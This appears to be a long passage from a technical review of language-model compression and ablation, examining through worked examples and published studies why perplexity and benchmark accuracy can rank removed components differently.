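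Staats and colleagues also conjecture that pruning small singular values from an aligned model, meaning one given additional training to behave as its developers intend, could erase its alignment. Their experiment used BERT and yes/no questions, and they didn't test a chat model or measure refusals of harmful requests. The abstract of the NeurIPS version omits the suggestion. Even if fine-tuning for BoolQ is fragile under this kind of removal, other behaviours a model learns late may not be equally fragile. It is plausible, though, that alignment uses the same directions as fine-tuning on BoolQ, since both start from pretrained weights and change them relatively little. Testing the conjecture would require removing deciles one at a time from a chat model, comparing those whose removal raises the loss on general text equally, and checking whether removing the one with the smallest singular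 values reduces refusals most.

### Two measures on two models

The February 2025 version contains both a ranking by perplexity and a ranking by accuracy, so it looks like a good place to find out whether the two measures agree. Unfortunately, they come from very different experiments:

| | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Pythia-410m | BERT |
| Predicts a token from | The preceding text | The text on both sides |
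| Fine-tuned on a task | No | Yes, on BoolQ |
| Decile removed from | One type of matrix | All types at once |
| Test data | Novels | Yes/no questions |

Any of these differences could change how the deciles rank. If the smallest decile came third by accuracy and sixth by perplexity, the reason might be the measure, but it might equally be that only one model had been fine-tuned. Agreement would be just as hard to interpret. The October 2024 version scored BERT by accuracy, so it doesn't help. The study is evidence that small singular values can matter by either measure, but we can't use it to judge whether perplexity is a good substitute for accuracy.

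A fair comparison would apply both measures to the same components of the same model. One experiment that needs little computing power would be to fine-tune Pythia-410m on BoolQ and apply the same 60 removals to the pretrained and fine-tuned models. For each of the 120 altered models, one would record the loss on held-out text, BoolQ accuracy and the probability of the correct answer, then rank the removals by each measure. The correlation between the fine-tuned model's rankings would reflect only the choice of measure, and the correlation between the two models' perplexity rankings would reflect only the fine-tuning. The pretrained model's accuracy may be too close to chance to be useful, but the probability of the correct answer could still change.

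Comparing rankings of only ten deciles would be a weak test, because two unrelated rankings of ten items would have a correlation above 0.65 or below −0.65 about 5% of the time. Comparing all 60 components is a better test, although deciles of the same matrices are not really independent.

### Choosing which singular values to discard

Compression methods usually discard the smallest singular values first. This keeps the matrix as close as possible to the original, because the total squared error in its entries is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. The results for Pythia's up-projections suggest that the closest matrix doesn't always give the best text predictions.

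Discarding the smallest singular values saves no more storage than discarding the same number of larger ones. An up-projection of 1,024 by 4,096 has about 4.2 million weights, and each singular value we keep requires storing 5,120 numbers, whatever its size. We therefore save space only if we discard at least 205 of the 1,024, slightly more than two deciles. We could discard two middle deciles and a few more singular values instead of the smallest ones, but the results from Staats and colleagues don't establish whether that would do less damage. They scored each decile with the other nine in place, and removing either middle decile alone could be harmless because the other makes up for the loss.

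Another rule is to discard every singular value inside the Marchenko-Pastur limits as noise. Unlike the usual rule, this would keep the small outliers. It also requires no text. But the frozen image network is evidence against this rule, because its later layers depended on the part of the matrix that looked random.

In 2022, Hsu and colleagues scaled each row of the matrix by its importance before truncating, then undid the scaling afterward. They estimated each weight's importance as the average squared slope of the loss with respect to that weight, summed these values across each row, and multiplied the row by the square root of the sum. For example, a 2 × 2 matrix might have 3 and 1 on its diagonal, zeros elsewhere, and row importances of 1 and 25. Plain truncation discards the 1, but scaling turns the diagonal entries into 3 and 5, so the weighted method discards the 3. This scaling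 accounts for how sensitive the loss is to the matrix's weights, whereas ASVD's accounts for the size of the matrix's inputs. With either method, a component with a small singular value can be kept over one with a larger value.

The unembedding, which turns the last block's output into logits, has 1,024 columns and roughly 50,000 rows in Pythia-410m, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. In a random matrix of that shape, the largest singular value would be only about a third larger than the smallest, so a very small singular value in the unembedding is hard to explain by chance.

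A large singular value in the unembedding matrix can be irrelevant to the model's predictions if its direction adds the same number to every logit, because the softmax gives the same probabilities with or without it. Zeroing a singular value near zero in this matrix also changes little, because its direction has almost no direct effect on the logits. But attention heads and feed-forward layers earlier in the model can still use that direction in the vectors that pass between blocks.

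The direction can also affect the predictions through the final normalisation, which divides the vector by its overall size before the unembedding. If the part of the vector that directly affects the logits has a length of 3, and the part along directions with almost no direct effect has a length of 4, the total length is 5. Normalisation then leaves the first part at 0.6 of the length it would have without the second, which makes all the logits smaller and the predictions less confident. Experimenters need to state whether they removed such directions from the unembedding or from the vectors themselves, because the first could leave perplexity unchanged while the second raises it sharply.

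## Why perplexity and task accuracy can rank components differently

Perplexity and accuracy can rank the same components of the same model differently without either ranking being wrong. Perplexity depends on the probability the model gives to the text that came next, while multiple-choice accuracy depends only on which answer scores highest. Several common kinds of damage change one measure a lot and the other very little.

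### The level of a probability and the order of the answers

Take a question with two possible answers, each five tokens long. The intact model gives the right answer a log-probability of −10 and the wrong one −12. Now remove one of two components, A or B:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Lead of the right answer | Model's choice | Perplexity of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | −10 | −12 | 2 | Right | 7.4 |
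| Without A | −13 | −15 | 2 | Right | 13.5 |
| Without B | −11.2 | −11 | −0.2 | Wrong | 9.4 |

Removing component A makes both answers about 20 times less likely but leaves the right answer's lead unchanged. Removing component B lowers the right answer's log-probability by only 1.2 nats, but raises the wrong answer's by 1 nat, which puts the wrong answer ahead. A therefore ranks higher by perplexity, even though only removing B changes accuracy. A component like A might hold something that helps predict both answers, such as the benchmark's style of phrasing answers.

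Accuracy also reflects only the net change in correct answers. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that compressed models often score about as well as the originals even though many answers have changed, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. If removing a component makes 60 of 1,000 answers wrong and corrects 55 others, accuracy falls by only half a percentage point.

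When the damage is spread over a whole model, though, larger shifts in the output probabilities usually come with more changes in the top predictions. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models with the originals, recording the KL divergence and the share of tokens for which the top prediction changed. When two copies of the same model, tested on the same text, differed in that share by at least 10%, the copy with the smaller divergence had more changed predictions in only 0.2% of pairs. This is probably because compression shifts the logits much as random noise would. Removing one component with a specific role may not resemble noise, so the result is only weak evidence that the same pattern holds for ablations.

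A changed token does not always make the answer wrong. Felicio pruned Gemma-3-4B, a Google model, in two ways that gave the same divergence (0.10 nats) and nearly the same share of changed tokens on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. Deleting the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while pruning with the Wanda method raised it by 4.8.

The ranking also depends on which alternatives the right answer has to outscore. In a multiple-choice test, it has to score higher than perhaps three others, but when the model writes its own answer, each token has to score higher than the rest of the vocabulary. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B with Wanda and asked the same questions in both formats. Among the questions that the intact model had answered correctly both ways, the pruned model could still pick the answer from a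 list but no longer wrote it for 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

In such cases, the median rank of the answer's first token was 3.5 out of a vocabulary of about 152,000, compared with 17 for questions that the intact model had already failed to answer. Some of the correct picks must have been lucky guesses, but luck would not explain why the token still ranked so high. A fall from first place to third or fourth usually means a lower probability, so perplexity on the answer would rise while multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same.

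### Concentrated and widespread damage

Suppose one ablation adds 5 nats to the loss on one token in a hundred, and another adds 0.05 nats on every token. Both raise the average loss by 0.05 nats, which increases a perplexity of 10 to about 10.5. But the first makes the affected tokens about 150 times less likely, reducing a probability of 0.9 to 0.006. The second reduces 0.9 to 0.86, which would rarely change the model's answer.

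The same perplexity increase can accompany different drops in task accuracy. If an answer is a 20-token calculation in which every token has to be right, and the affected tokens occur at random, the first ablation makes about 18% of the answers wrong. If the affected tokens never occur in a benchmark's answers, the ablation may make none of them wrong.

It would be too simple to conclude that concentrated damage is always worse. Real widespread damage raises some probabilities and lowers others, and the small average hides larger shifts in both directions. For small changes,

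KL divergence ≈ ½ × Var(Δz)

where Δz is the change in the logits, and the variance weights each token by its probability. If the intact model's probabilities are accurate, the KL divergence is also the expected rise in loss. A rise of 0.05 nats then corresponds to typical logit changes of √(2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.32, enough to overturn many close calls.

Felicio's measurements imply that a divergence of 0.05 nats changes the top prediction for about 10% of tokens in Wikipedia text, but only about 5% in solutions to maths problems, where most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence. However, when two words are almost equally likely in prose, either is often acceptable, as with "big" and "large", whereas one wrong digit can ruin a calculation.

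### Rare skills and untested skills

The component for chemical formulas in an earlier example had a tiny effect on average loss because formulas are rare. It can still get a high importance score from a benchmark that includes questions about formulas. Similarly, removing a component that matters only for Swahili would barely change perplexity on a corpus with very little Swahili, but it might greatly reduce accuracy on questions in Swahili. Accuracy on English questions would stay the same.

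Pruning by Wen and colleagues lowered accuracy in open-ended answers by 1.1 points in English and by 21.3 points in Swahili. Someone who tested only English text and English questions might have seen little change in either perplexity or task accuracy.

Benchmarks usually test far fewer of a model's abilities than a general corpus does. A model can lose a component that closes brackets in code, or one that keeps a story in the past tense, without losing any accuracy on BoolQ. General text contains some code and many past-tense verbs, so removing either component would raise perplexity.

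Much of any novel consists of punctuation, articles and word endings. A component that predicts these well could rank near the top by perplexity but near the bottom by accuracy on science questions.

### Thresholds and the floor at chance

Suppose that the right answer leads the wrong one by 2 nats and that three components each contribute 0.8 nats to the lead. Removing one component reduces the lead to 1.2 nats, removing two reduces it to 0.4, and removing all three puts the wrong answer ahead by 0.4. If an experimenter removes each component alone, accuracy on this question doesn't change, so each component scores zero. If the experimenter removes them one after another, accuracy drops only at the third removal, so the whole drop is attributed to whichever component is removed last.

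A benchmark smooths this out because it has many questions with different leads. The drop in accuracy then depends mainly on how many leads are small enough for the ablation to reverse. If few are, accuracy stays nearly flat at first and may fall steeply later.

In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern when they deleted layers one by one from three models. They tracked the average difference between the logit of the correct option and that of the highest-scoring wrong option. This difference could shrink without much loss of accuracy, but once it stayed negative through all the remaining layers, accuracy collapsed.

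Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse to damage to the layers that prepare the decision. In the intact Llama3-8B, the difference becomes positive only around layer 18, and deletions before that point did the most harm. Their explanation may be right, but accuracy would also plateau and then fall if the difference shrank steadily, so a sudden drop in accuracy alone is not evidence of a sudden change inside the model.

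Loss can also worsen abruptly. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), deleting layers brought both loss and question-answering accuracy to the level of random guessing at about the same point. The two diverged only after retraining repaired some of the damage. Loss on C4 then rose slowly and steadily as more layers were deleted, including over the range where accuracy collapsed. This is good evidence that accuracy can drop abruptly while loss changes smoothly, but it comes from retrained models rather than plain ablations.

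On a four-option multiple-choice task, accuracy normally can't fall much below 25%. If ablating one component raises the loss to 5 nats per token (a perplexity of 148) and ablating another raises it to 10 (a perplexity of 22,026), both ablations would probably reduce accuracy to chance. The two components would then tie as the most important by accuracy, even though perplexity ranks the second higher.

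The floor is also a problem when the intact model is weak. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes and tested them on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. Accuracy stayed around 25%, which is chance, until the training loss fell to about 2.2 nats. Removing components from a model above that loss would not show which ones matter for MMLU. Measuring the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy would not have helped much, because in these models it began to improve at about the same loss.

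### Changes in confidence

An ablation can also make predictions more or less confident without changing the top token. For example, dividing all the logits at a position by 2 changes the loss because it flattens the probabilities, but it leaves the tokens in the same order.

Some real components have almost exactly this effect. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last feed-forward part, where a neuron is one entry of the expanded vector. In GPT-2, a few neurons with large output weights write almost entirely along directions that the unembedding nearly cancels. The final normalisation then shrinks all the logits, as in the earlier example of a vector of length 5. When the researchers replaced these neurons' activations with their averages, the model's confidence changed, but its top token seldom did. The loss changed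 much less when they held the scale of the normalisation fixed.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) is a good check on this explanation. Ablating the three strongest of these neurons changed the loss substantially in the ordinary GPT-2 models but barely changed it in versions fine-tuned to work without normalisation.

One neuron in GPT-2 slightly raises the loss on tokens that the model predicts correctly, but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. A component like this could rank high by perplexity even if it contributes nothing to accuracy.

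A pure change in confidence can change the model's answer in the cloze format, where answers can have several tokens, but not in the lettered format, where each option is a single letter. Suppose that answer X is one token with a probability of 0.3, and answer Y is two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 each. The only other option has a probability of 0.1 at the first step and 0.4 at the second. The model chooses Y, which has a total probability of 0.36. Halving all the logits gives X a probability of 0.33 and Y only 0.26, so the model chooses X instead.

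### Equal perplexity at different accuracies

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, worked out the trade-off between confidence and accuracy for a simplified case. The task has two possible answers, and the model always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. If it is right on a share a of the questions, the loss is

L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

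Now let the confidence change to c′. The accuracy that would keep the perplexity exactly the same is

a′ = (L + ln(1 − c′)) / (ln(1 − c′) − ln c′)

Plotting a′, the accuracy that keeps perplexity constant, against the change in confidence gives an iso-perplexity curve. For instance, a model with 80% accuracy and a confidence of 0.8 has a loss of 0.500 nats. If its confidence rises to 0.95, it needs 84.7% accuracy to keep that loss, so at 84% its perplexity would be higher than before, even though its accuracy had improved. Perplexity can also improve while accuracy falls if the model is underconfident. For a model with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.6, raising the confidence to 0.8 improves perplexity even if accuracy falls to 77%.

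This argument applies directly to ablations because the intact and the altered model are two models tested on the same data. Here are two imaginary removals:

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss (nats) | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 80% | 0.80 | 0.500 | |
| Without C | 80% | 0.95 | 0.640 | 0.140 |
| Without D | 75% | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.062 |

C's score is more than twice D's, although only D's removal leads to more wrong answers.

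Real models are not equally confident about everything, and Veličković and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single confidence level that fits both a model's actual accuracy and its perplexity. The formula is therefore better for showing that a reversal is possible than for predicting one. Experimenters can remove much of the effect by dividing all the logits by a single number, chosen separately for the intact model and each altered one to minimize loss on calibration text. If an increase in loss on the test text then disappears, the ablation mainly changed overall confidence.

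To see how often perplexity and accuracy rank models differently, Veličković and colleagues trained a transformer to tell whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training (up to 16 bits), the correlation between log-perplexity and accuracy across the copies was −0.94, so lower perplexity almost always went with higher accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive. The most accurate copy on these longer strings was among the most confident and had one of the worst perplexities.

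These are snapshots of one model in training rather than ablations, and the task is artificial. Still, the result is a reason to trust a perplexity ranking less when the test text differs greatly from the training text.

### A theorem about long inputs

Veličković and colleagues also prove that a model can have a very low perplexity on a text that it gets wrong. The theorem assumes the following:

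- The model is a transformer that reads from left to right, with a kind of position encoding that includes most of those in common use.
- Its task is to copy a string of bits, and it always outputs the more probable bit.
- There is an infinite string of which it can copy every initial segment, however long, always giving the correct bit a probability of at least 1 − γ, where γ is less than a half.
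- No probability ever falls below some fixed minimum.

Then, for every large enough length, the model copies some other string of that length incorrectly, even though its loss on that string is at most slightly above −ln(1 − γ). If γ is zero, the loss on these strings approaches zero as they get longer.

The proof takes a long string that the model copies correctly and flips one bit. In such a model, changing a small enough fraction of the input barely changes the output probabilities, so the model still writes the original string and gets the flipped bit wrong. The loss on that bit can be large, but averaging divides it by the length of the string. In a string of 10,000 bits, a loss of 15 nats on one bit adds only 0.0015 nats to the average.

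The theorem has limited implications for ablations. It guarantees that such strings exist, not that they are common, and it compares different inputs to one model, whereas a perplexity increase compares two models on the same input. If both models make the same mistake, its contribution to the loss largely cancels out. The division by length does apply to ablations, so if removing a component spoils the prediction of a single crucial token in each long passage, the average loss will barely rise. But this follows from the arithmetic of averages without the theorem, which doesn't show that perplexity misranks any particular component.

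### Loss and skill across whole models

Developers still have good reasons to use loss as a guide to what a model can do. Du and colleagues followed three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights through training and tested them on 12 benchmarks in English and Chinese. The rank correlation between loss and score was between −0.80 and −0.996 on every benchmark. Models of different sizes scored about equally well at the same loss.

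That result holds for a fixed corpus, tokenizer and architecture, but the link also appears across more varied models. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, measured the losses of 90 public models on text from nearly 10,000 websites. These losses predicted fairly well how held-out models would rank on a benchmark. The prediction favoured sites whose losses best tracked the benchmark instead of averaging all sites equally. The sites varied a lot, with the correlation measure ranging from −0.07 to 0.32 in one collection of web text.

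The rise in loss when a component is removed may not match how much skill the model loses. Models in a family differ mainly in size and amount of training, and more of either tends to improve grammar, factual knowledge and arithmetic together, so the average loss can predict arithmetic scores even if hardly any of the text contains arithmetic. Du and colleagues point out that the average loss is not the loss on a benchmark's answers. The two fall together during training, but an ablation can raise one without the other. If a component matters only for arithmetic, removing it produces a model with nearly the same average loss and much worse arithmetic, a combination that ordinary training would be unlikely to produce.

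The exceptions that Thrush and colleagues found fit this explanation. Their method predicted models with unusual architectures well but did worse on many models trained on unusual data, such as code or the output of another model. Those models probably had an unusual mix of skills for their loss, and a model with a single component removed may too. Compression can also disturb the link between perplexity and accuracy. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (Xu, 2026) reports that how closely the two move together varies widely between benchmarks.

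The correlation between loss and accuracy also depends on how widely the losses vary. Suppose accuracy falls by 50 points for each additional nat of loss, with a random scatter of 1 point around that line. If a group of models has losses spread evenly over 1 nat, the correlation is −0.998. Removing small components may produce losses that differ by no more than 0.02 nats. Over that range, the same line and scatter give a correlation of only about −0.28.

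## Experiments that compare perplexity with task accuracy

Some experiments remove a single component, such as one block or part of one matrix, to test directly how much it matters for perplexity and for task accuracy. Others compress whole models in several ways and check whether the model with the lower perplexity also answers more questions correctly. Whole-model experiments are more common but reveal less about individual components. Nearly all of the experiments measure perplexity on general text and accuracy on a benchmark, so a disagreement between the two may come from the different data rather than the different measures.

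### Truncating one matrix

One of the oldest experiments shows the most striking disagreement between perplexity and accuracy. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) removed the smallest singular values from one matrix at a time in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They tried different matrices, blocks and amounts, and kept the removal that gave the highest accuracy. On CounterFact, which asks for facts such as a person's mother tongue, the best single removal raised accuracy from 13.3% to 24.1% without retraining. Perplexity on the Pile got slightly worse, rising from 4.8 to 5.0 when they removed singular values from an up-projection and to 4.9 when they removed them from a down-projection.

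These are increases in loss of about 0.04 and 0.02 nats. Because the perplexities are given to only one decimal place, the smaller increase could be anything from zero to 0.04 nats. The removed singular values were therefore slightly useful or made no difference as measured by perplexity, but were harmful as measured by accuracy on CounterFact.

The conflicting results come mostly from measuring on two kinds of text, rather than from a difference between perplexity and accuracy. Both accuracy and loss improved on CounterFact, where the loss on the answers fell from 5.78 to 5.05 nats. Sharma and colleagues noticed that when the intact model got a CounterFact question wrong, it often answered with a common word like "the" or "of". Common words are good guesses in ordinary text, so singular values that make them more likely could lower the loss on the Pile while keeping a rarer name from being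 the model's top answer.

They repeated the search with three models on eight datasets. Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases. Loss on the same dataset fell in 16 of these but rose in the other six, so the two measures gave opposite results on the same questions. The largest such difference was in predicting a person's gender from a short biography, where GPT-J's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 97.5% but its loss rose from 3.86 to 4.20 nats. A loss of 3.86 corresponds to a probability of only about 2% for the right answer. Most of the rest probably went to words that weren't among the options, which affects the loss but not the accuracy.

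Sharma and colleagues selected each removal by its accuracy, so their results show that some removals help, but not that small singular values usually do harm. In GPT-J, truncating the feed-forward matrices of early blocks made the answers worse, and truncation helped only from around block 20. They selected removals on a fifth of each dataset and tested them on the rest to guard against lucky picks. But they report perplexity on the Pile only for the removals they selected. Plotting the change in Pile loss against the change in accuracy for every removal they tried would show how well the two measures agree in ranking removals, and would need no new method.

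### Removing one block at a time

The way answers are scored can change which blocks rank as most important, even when the questions stay the same. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single blocks from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on MMLU in three ways. Two used the probabilities the model gave to the answers, and the third let the model write until it reached a final answer. With the probability-based scores, only the earliest blocks seemed to matter much. When the model had to write, removing middle or late blocks also caused large drops in accuracy.

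This comparison is between two kinds of accuracy, but it is relevant to perplexity. The evaluator supplies the text for both perplexity and probability-based scores, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Perplexity therefore probably misses some of the damage that appears when the model writes. Song and colleagues conclude that probability-based tests substantially underestimate how fragile compressed models are. This conclusion is convincing for MMLU, because both kinds of test used the same questions and the same removals.

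Their broader conclusion, that knowledge and retrieval depend on early blocks while reasoning depends on late ones, is weaker. Here are some of the tests behind it:

| Test on LLaMA-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B | Scored by | Blocks whose removal did most harm |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | Probabilities | Early |
| Looking up a value stored in the prompt | Probabilities | The first few |
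| MathQA (multiple-choice maths) | Probabilities | Early and middle |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | Written answers | Middle and late |

The knowledge and retrieval tests were scored using the probabilities the model assigned to answers, while GSM8K was scored on answers the model wrote out. The MMLU results show that scoring written answers can by itself make late blocks look more important. Scoring the same GSM8K problems by the probability of the correct solution would separate the effect of the task from the effect of the scoring method.

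The evidence on GSM8K is also mixed. With one or four worked examples in the prompt, the blocks that mattered most in Qwen3-8B, which has 36 blocks, included an early one, block 6, as well as blocks 23 and 35. In another test, Song and colleagues found that early and middle blocks mattered most in LLaMA-3.1-8B and in a version of it trained to imitate a stronger model.

They also removed single attention heads from the last block of Qwen3-8B. A few of these removals lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 60 points, while most made little difference. Heads that share keys and values showed similar drops, so they are not independent examples. Such large drops are good evidence that GSM8K accuracy depends on these heads, but it is too early to call them "reasoning heads", because accuracy would fall just as far if the model could no longer finish its answer properly. It would help to measure how much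 removing the same heads raises perplexity on general text, since a small increase would mean that such text is a poor way to find them.

### Blocks chosen by perplexity or by answers

The 2026 study *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* comes closest to directly comparing perplexity and task accuracy as ways of choosing which blocks to remove. Kim and colleagues removed seven or nine blocks from three 8B models, choosing them either by perplexity on C4 or by a task likelihood margin, which is how far the model favours the right answer over wrong ones on commonsense questions. The margin is a graded score, so it can change even when accuracy stays the same.

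Searches guided by perplexity mostly selected neighbouring blocks in the middle and later parts of the model, while those guided by the margin selected blocks that were more spread out. The selection also depended on the search method. Kim and colleagues measured the overlap between two sets of blocks as the number of blocks in both sets divided by the number in at least one. Seven search methods guided by perplexity had an average overlap of 0.63 on the LLaMA models but 0.36 on Qwen3. With the margin, the average was 0.51 over all three models.

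One-shot removal is the clearest test of how the two measures rank single components, because it scores each block alone. In this table, perplexity is the average over WikiText-2, C4 and LAMBADA, and accuracy is the average over six benchmarks:

| Model | Blocks removed | Perplexity, chosen by perplexity | Perplexity, chosen by margin | Accuracy, chosen by perplexity | Accuracy, chosen by margin |
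|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 7 | 19.4 | 40.8 | 55.5% | 58.0% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 9 | 28.5 | 139 | 54.8% | 52.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 7 | 21.0 | 166 | 59.3% | 62.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 9 | 28.2 | 1,006 | 56.0% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 25.4 | 7,165 | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 9 | 32.4 | 54,071 | 54.7% | 53.3% |

The intact models have perplexities between 10 and 16 and accuracies of about 75%. Choosing blocks by the margin instead of by perplexity made perplexity 2 to 1,700 times as high, but improved accuracy in only three of the six cases. Averaged over all seven search methods, accuracy was higher with the margin in five cases (by 0.3 to 2.6 points) and lower in the sixth (by 1.1 points).

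Perplexity did surprisingly well, given that the margin had an advantage in this comparison. The margin's calibration questions came from the training sets of commonsense benchmarks like those in the test, whereas C4 is ordinary web text. For a general-purpose model, choosing by perplexity is clearly better here, since it loses at most a few points of accuracy and avoids ruining the model's text predictions.

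The last Qwen3 model has an average perplexity of 54,071, but its accuracy at choosing between answers on these six benchmarks is still well above the roughly 38% expected from random guessing. Even a perplexity this high therefore does not mean that the model has lost all its knowledge.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the measure and the calibration text together. They therefore can't tell whether they got different blocks with perplexity and the margin because the two measure different things or because they computed perplexity on web pages and the margin on commonsense questions. Computing perplexity on the correct answers to the same commonsense questions would have shown which explanation was right.

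Whether perplexity predicts accuracy can also depend on the text used to measure perplexity. With nine blocks removed from LLaMA-3.1, iterative removal gave slightly lower perplexity than one-shot removal on C4, the corpus used for calibration (21.71 compared with 22.71, a difference of 0.05 nats). On WikiText-2, it gave much higher perplexity (34.77 compared with 20.85, a difference of 0.51 nats). Average accuracy was almost the same, at 55.7% for iterative removal and 56.0% for one-shot removal.

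### Rank correlations and the influence of BoolQ

Kim and colleagues also computed rank correlations between perplexity and accuracy across the seven search methods, where a positive value means that methods with lower perplexity tended to have higher accuracy. All six correlations were positive for the sets chosen by the margin (median 0.55), but five of the six were negative for the sets chosen by perplexity (median −0.27). They take this as evidence of a systematic mismatch, though they describe the correlations as general trends because each rests on only seven methods.

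With seven methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these correlations does. The seven results are also not fully independent, because different methods often chose the same blocks. In three of the six settings with perplexity, the seven methods produced only five different models.

There is a bigger problem with the average accuracy. When seven blocks were removed from LLaMA-3 by perplexity, BoolQ accuracy varied by 19 points between search methods, while no other benchmark varied by more than about 8. BoolQ therefore had a large influence on which method came first. Recalculating the correlations from the published tables without BoolQ changes the sign of every negative one:

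| Model | Blocks removed by perplexity | Correlation, all six benchmarks | Correlation without BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 7 | −0.78 | +0.19 |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 9 | −0.42 | +0.42 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 7 | −0.08 | +0.12 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 9 | −0.46 | +0.79 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | −0.13 | +0.42 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9 | +0.11 | +1.00 |

The correlations for the sets chosen by the margin remain positive without BoolQ, though one of them falls to 0.02.

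Dropping a benchmark after seeing the results is generally dubious, but there is good reason to distrust BoolQ here. Of the 14 LLaMA-3 models pruned by perplexity, none scored above 62.5%, about what a model would get by always answering "yes". One scored 37.8%, about the score for always answering "no". On these models, BoolQ seems to measure mainly which of the two answers the model is biased toward. This bias can flip without any change in reading comprehension, so it adds a lot of noise to the average.

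The corrected table is still weak evidence that perplexity and accuracy agree, because it covers the same few overlapping sets of blocks. But the original table is not good evidence that they conflict.

BoolQ can't explain every disagreement of this kind. Yun and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, compared their own method, which removes blocks whose inputs are similar to those of other blocks, with the method from *Shortened LLaMA*, which scores blocks by perplexity. Here are the results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with perplexity averaged over three corpora and accuracy over nine benchmarks:

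| Model and method | Blocks removed | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | 8–12, 25, 26 | 18.6 | 49.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, similarity | 10, 22–27 | 42.0 | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, perplexity | 2, 15–18, 20, 21 | 21.1 | 54.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, similarity | 3, 11, 20, 29–32 | 27.9 | 56.7% |

The models pruned by perplexity had lower perplexity than those pruned by similarity, but also lower accuracy. The same was true when Yun and colleagues removed nine blocks from each model. For Llama-3.1-8B with seven blocks removed, the gap in average accuracy across nine benchmarks was 7.8 points. The similarity-pruned model scored 66.2% on BoolQ, so even if the perplexity-pruned model had answered "no" to every BoolQ question, this would account for only about 3 points of the gap, and the rest must come from other benchmarks.

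The positions of the removed blocks may explain this result. On Llama-3.1-8B, the perplexity method removed five neighbouring blocks in the first half of the model, while the similarity method removed six neighbouring blocks near the end. Perhaps the later blocks matter more for the exact probabilities of words than for choosing between answers. This is only a guess based on a few sets of blocks. Yun and colleagues also did not test written answers to maths problems, which were sensitive to late blocks in Song and colleagues' experiments. The perplexity method might have done better on such a test.

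### Correlations across compressed models

Xu examined whole compressed models from two families, Qwen3 (0.6 to 14 billion weights) and Google's Gemma3 (0.27 to 27 billion). She used four methods that replace matrices with smaller ones: plain truncation of the singular values, two versions of ASVD, and SVD-LLM, which adjusts the remaining numbers after truncation so that the matrix's outputs stay close to the original. She then calculated how strongly WikiText-2 perplexity and accuracy moved together on each benchmark:

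| Benchmark | Task | Scored on | Options | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Continue a description of an everyday scene | Whole answer | 4 | 0.77 |
| PIQA | Choose a practical solution | Whole answer | 2 | 0.75 |
| ARC, easier part | Science questions | Whole answer | 4 | 0.68 |
| ARC, harder part | Science questions | Whole answer | 4 | 0.62 |
| WinoGrande | Decide which of two things a sentence refers to | Whole answer | 2 | 0.45 |
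| BoolQ | Answer yes or no about a passage | One token | 2 | 0.20 |

Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation in accuracy that a straight-line relationship with perplexity would account for, which is about 59% for HellaSwag but only 4% for BoolQ. Someone choosing a compressed model by perplexity would therefore have a reasonable guide to its HellaSwag accuracy but almost none to its BoolQ accuracy.

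Xu explains the pattern by three properties of the benchmarks, the first of which is how they are scored. She argues that when the evaluator scores a whole answer, the answer's perplexity directly affects the score, while a single token gives no such cumulative signal. However, she notes that a change that affects all the answers equally leaves accuracy the same. Her correlations also use the perplexity of Wikipedia articles, not of the answers.

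BoolQ is also the only benchmark in the table that uses a single token, but it differs from the others in more than that. It has unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, every question has the same two options, and each question comes with a passage to read. Any of these differences could weaken the correlation. The results for pruned LLaMA-3 suggest that a drift towards "yes" or "no" is a plausible cause. One could test this by scoring the same BoolQ answers with balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on questions whose answer is "yes" and the accuracy on those whose answer is "no". A model that always gives the same answer then scores 50%, whichever answer it is. One could test the effect of single-token scoring by presenting the HellaSwag questions with lettered options, so that the model answers with one token.

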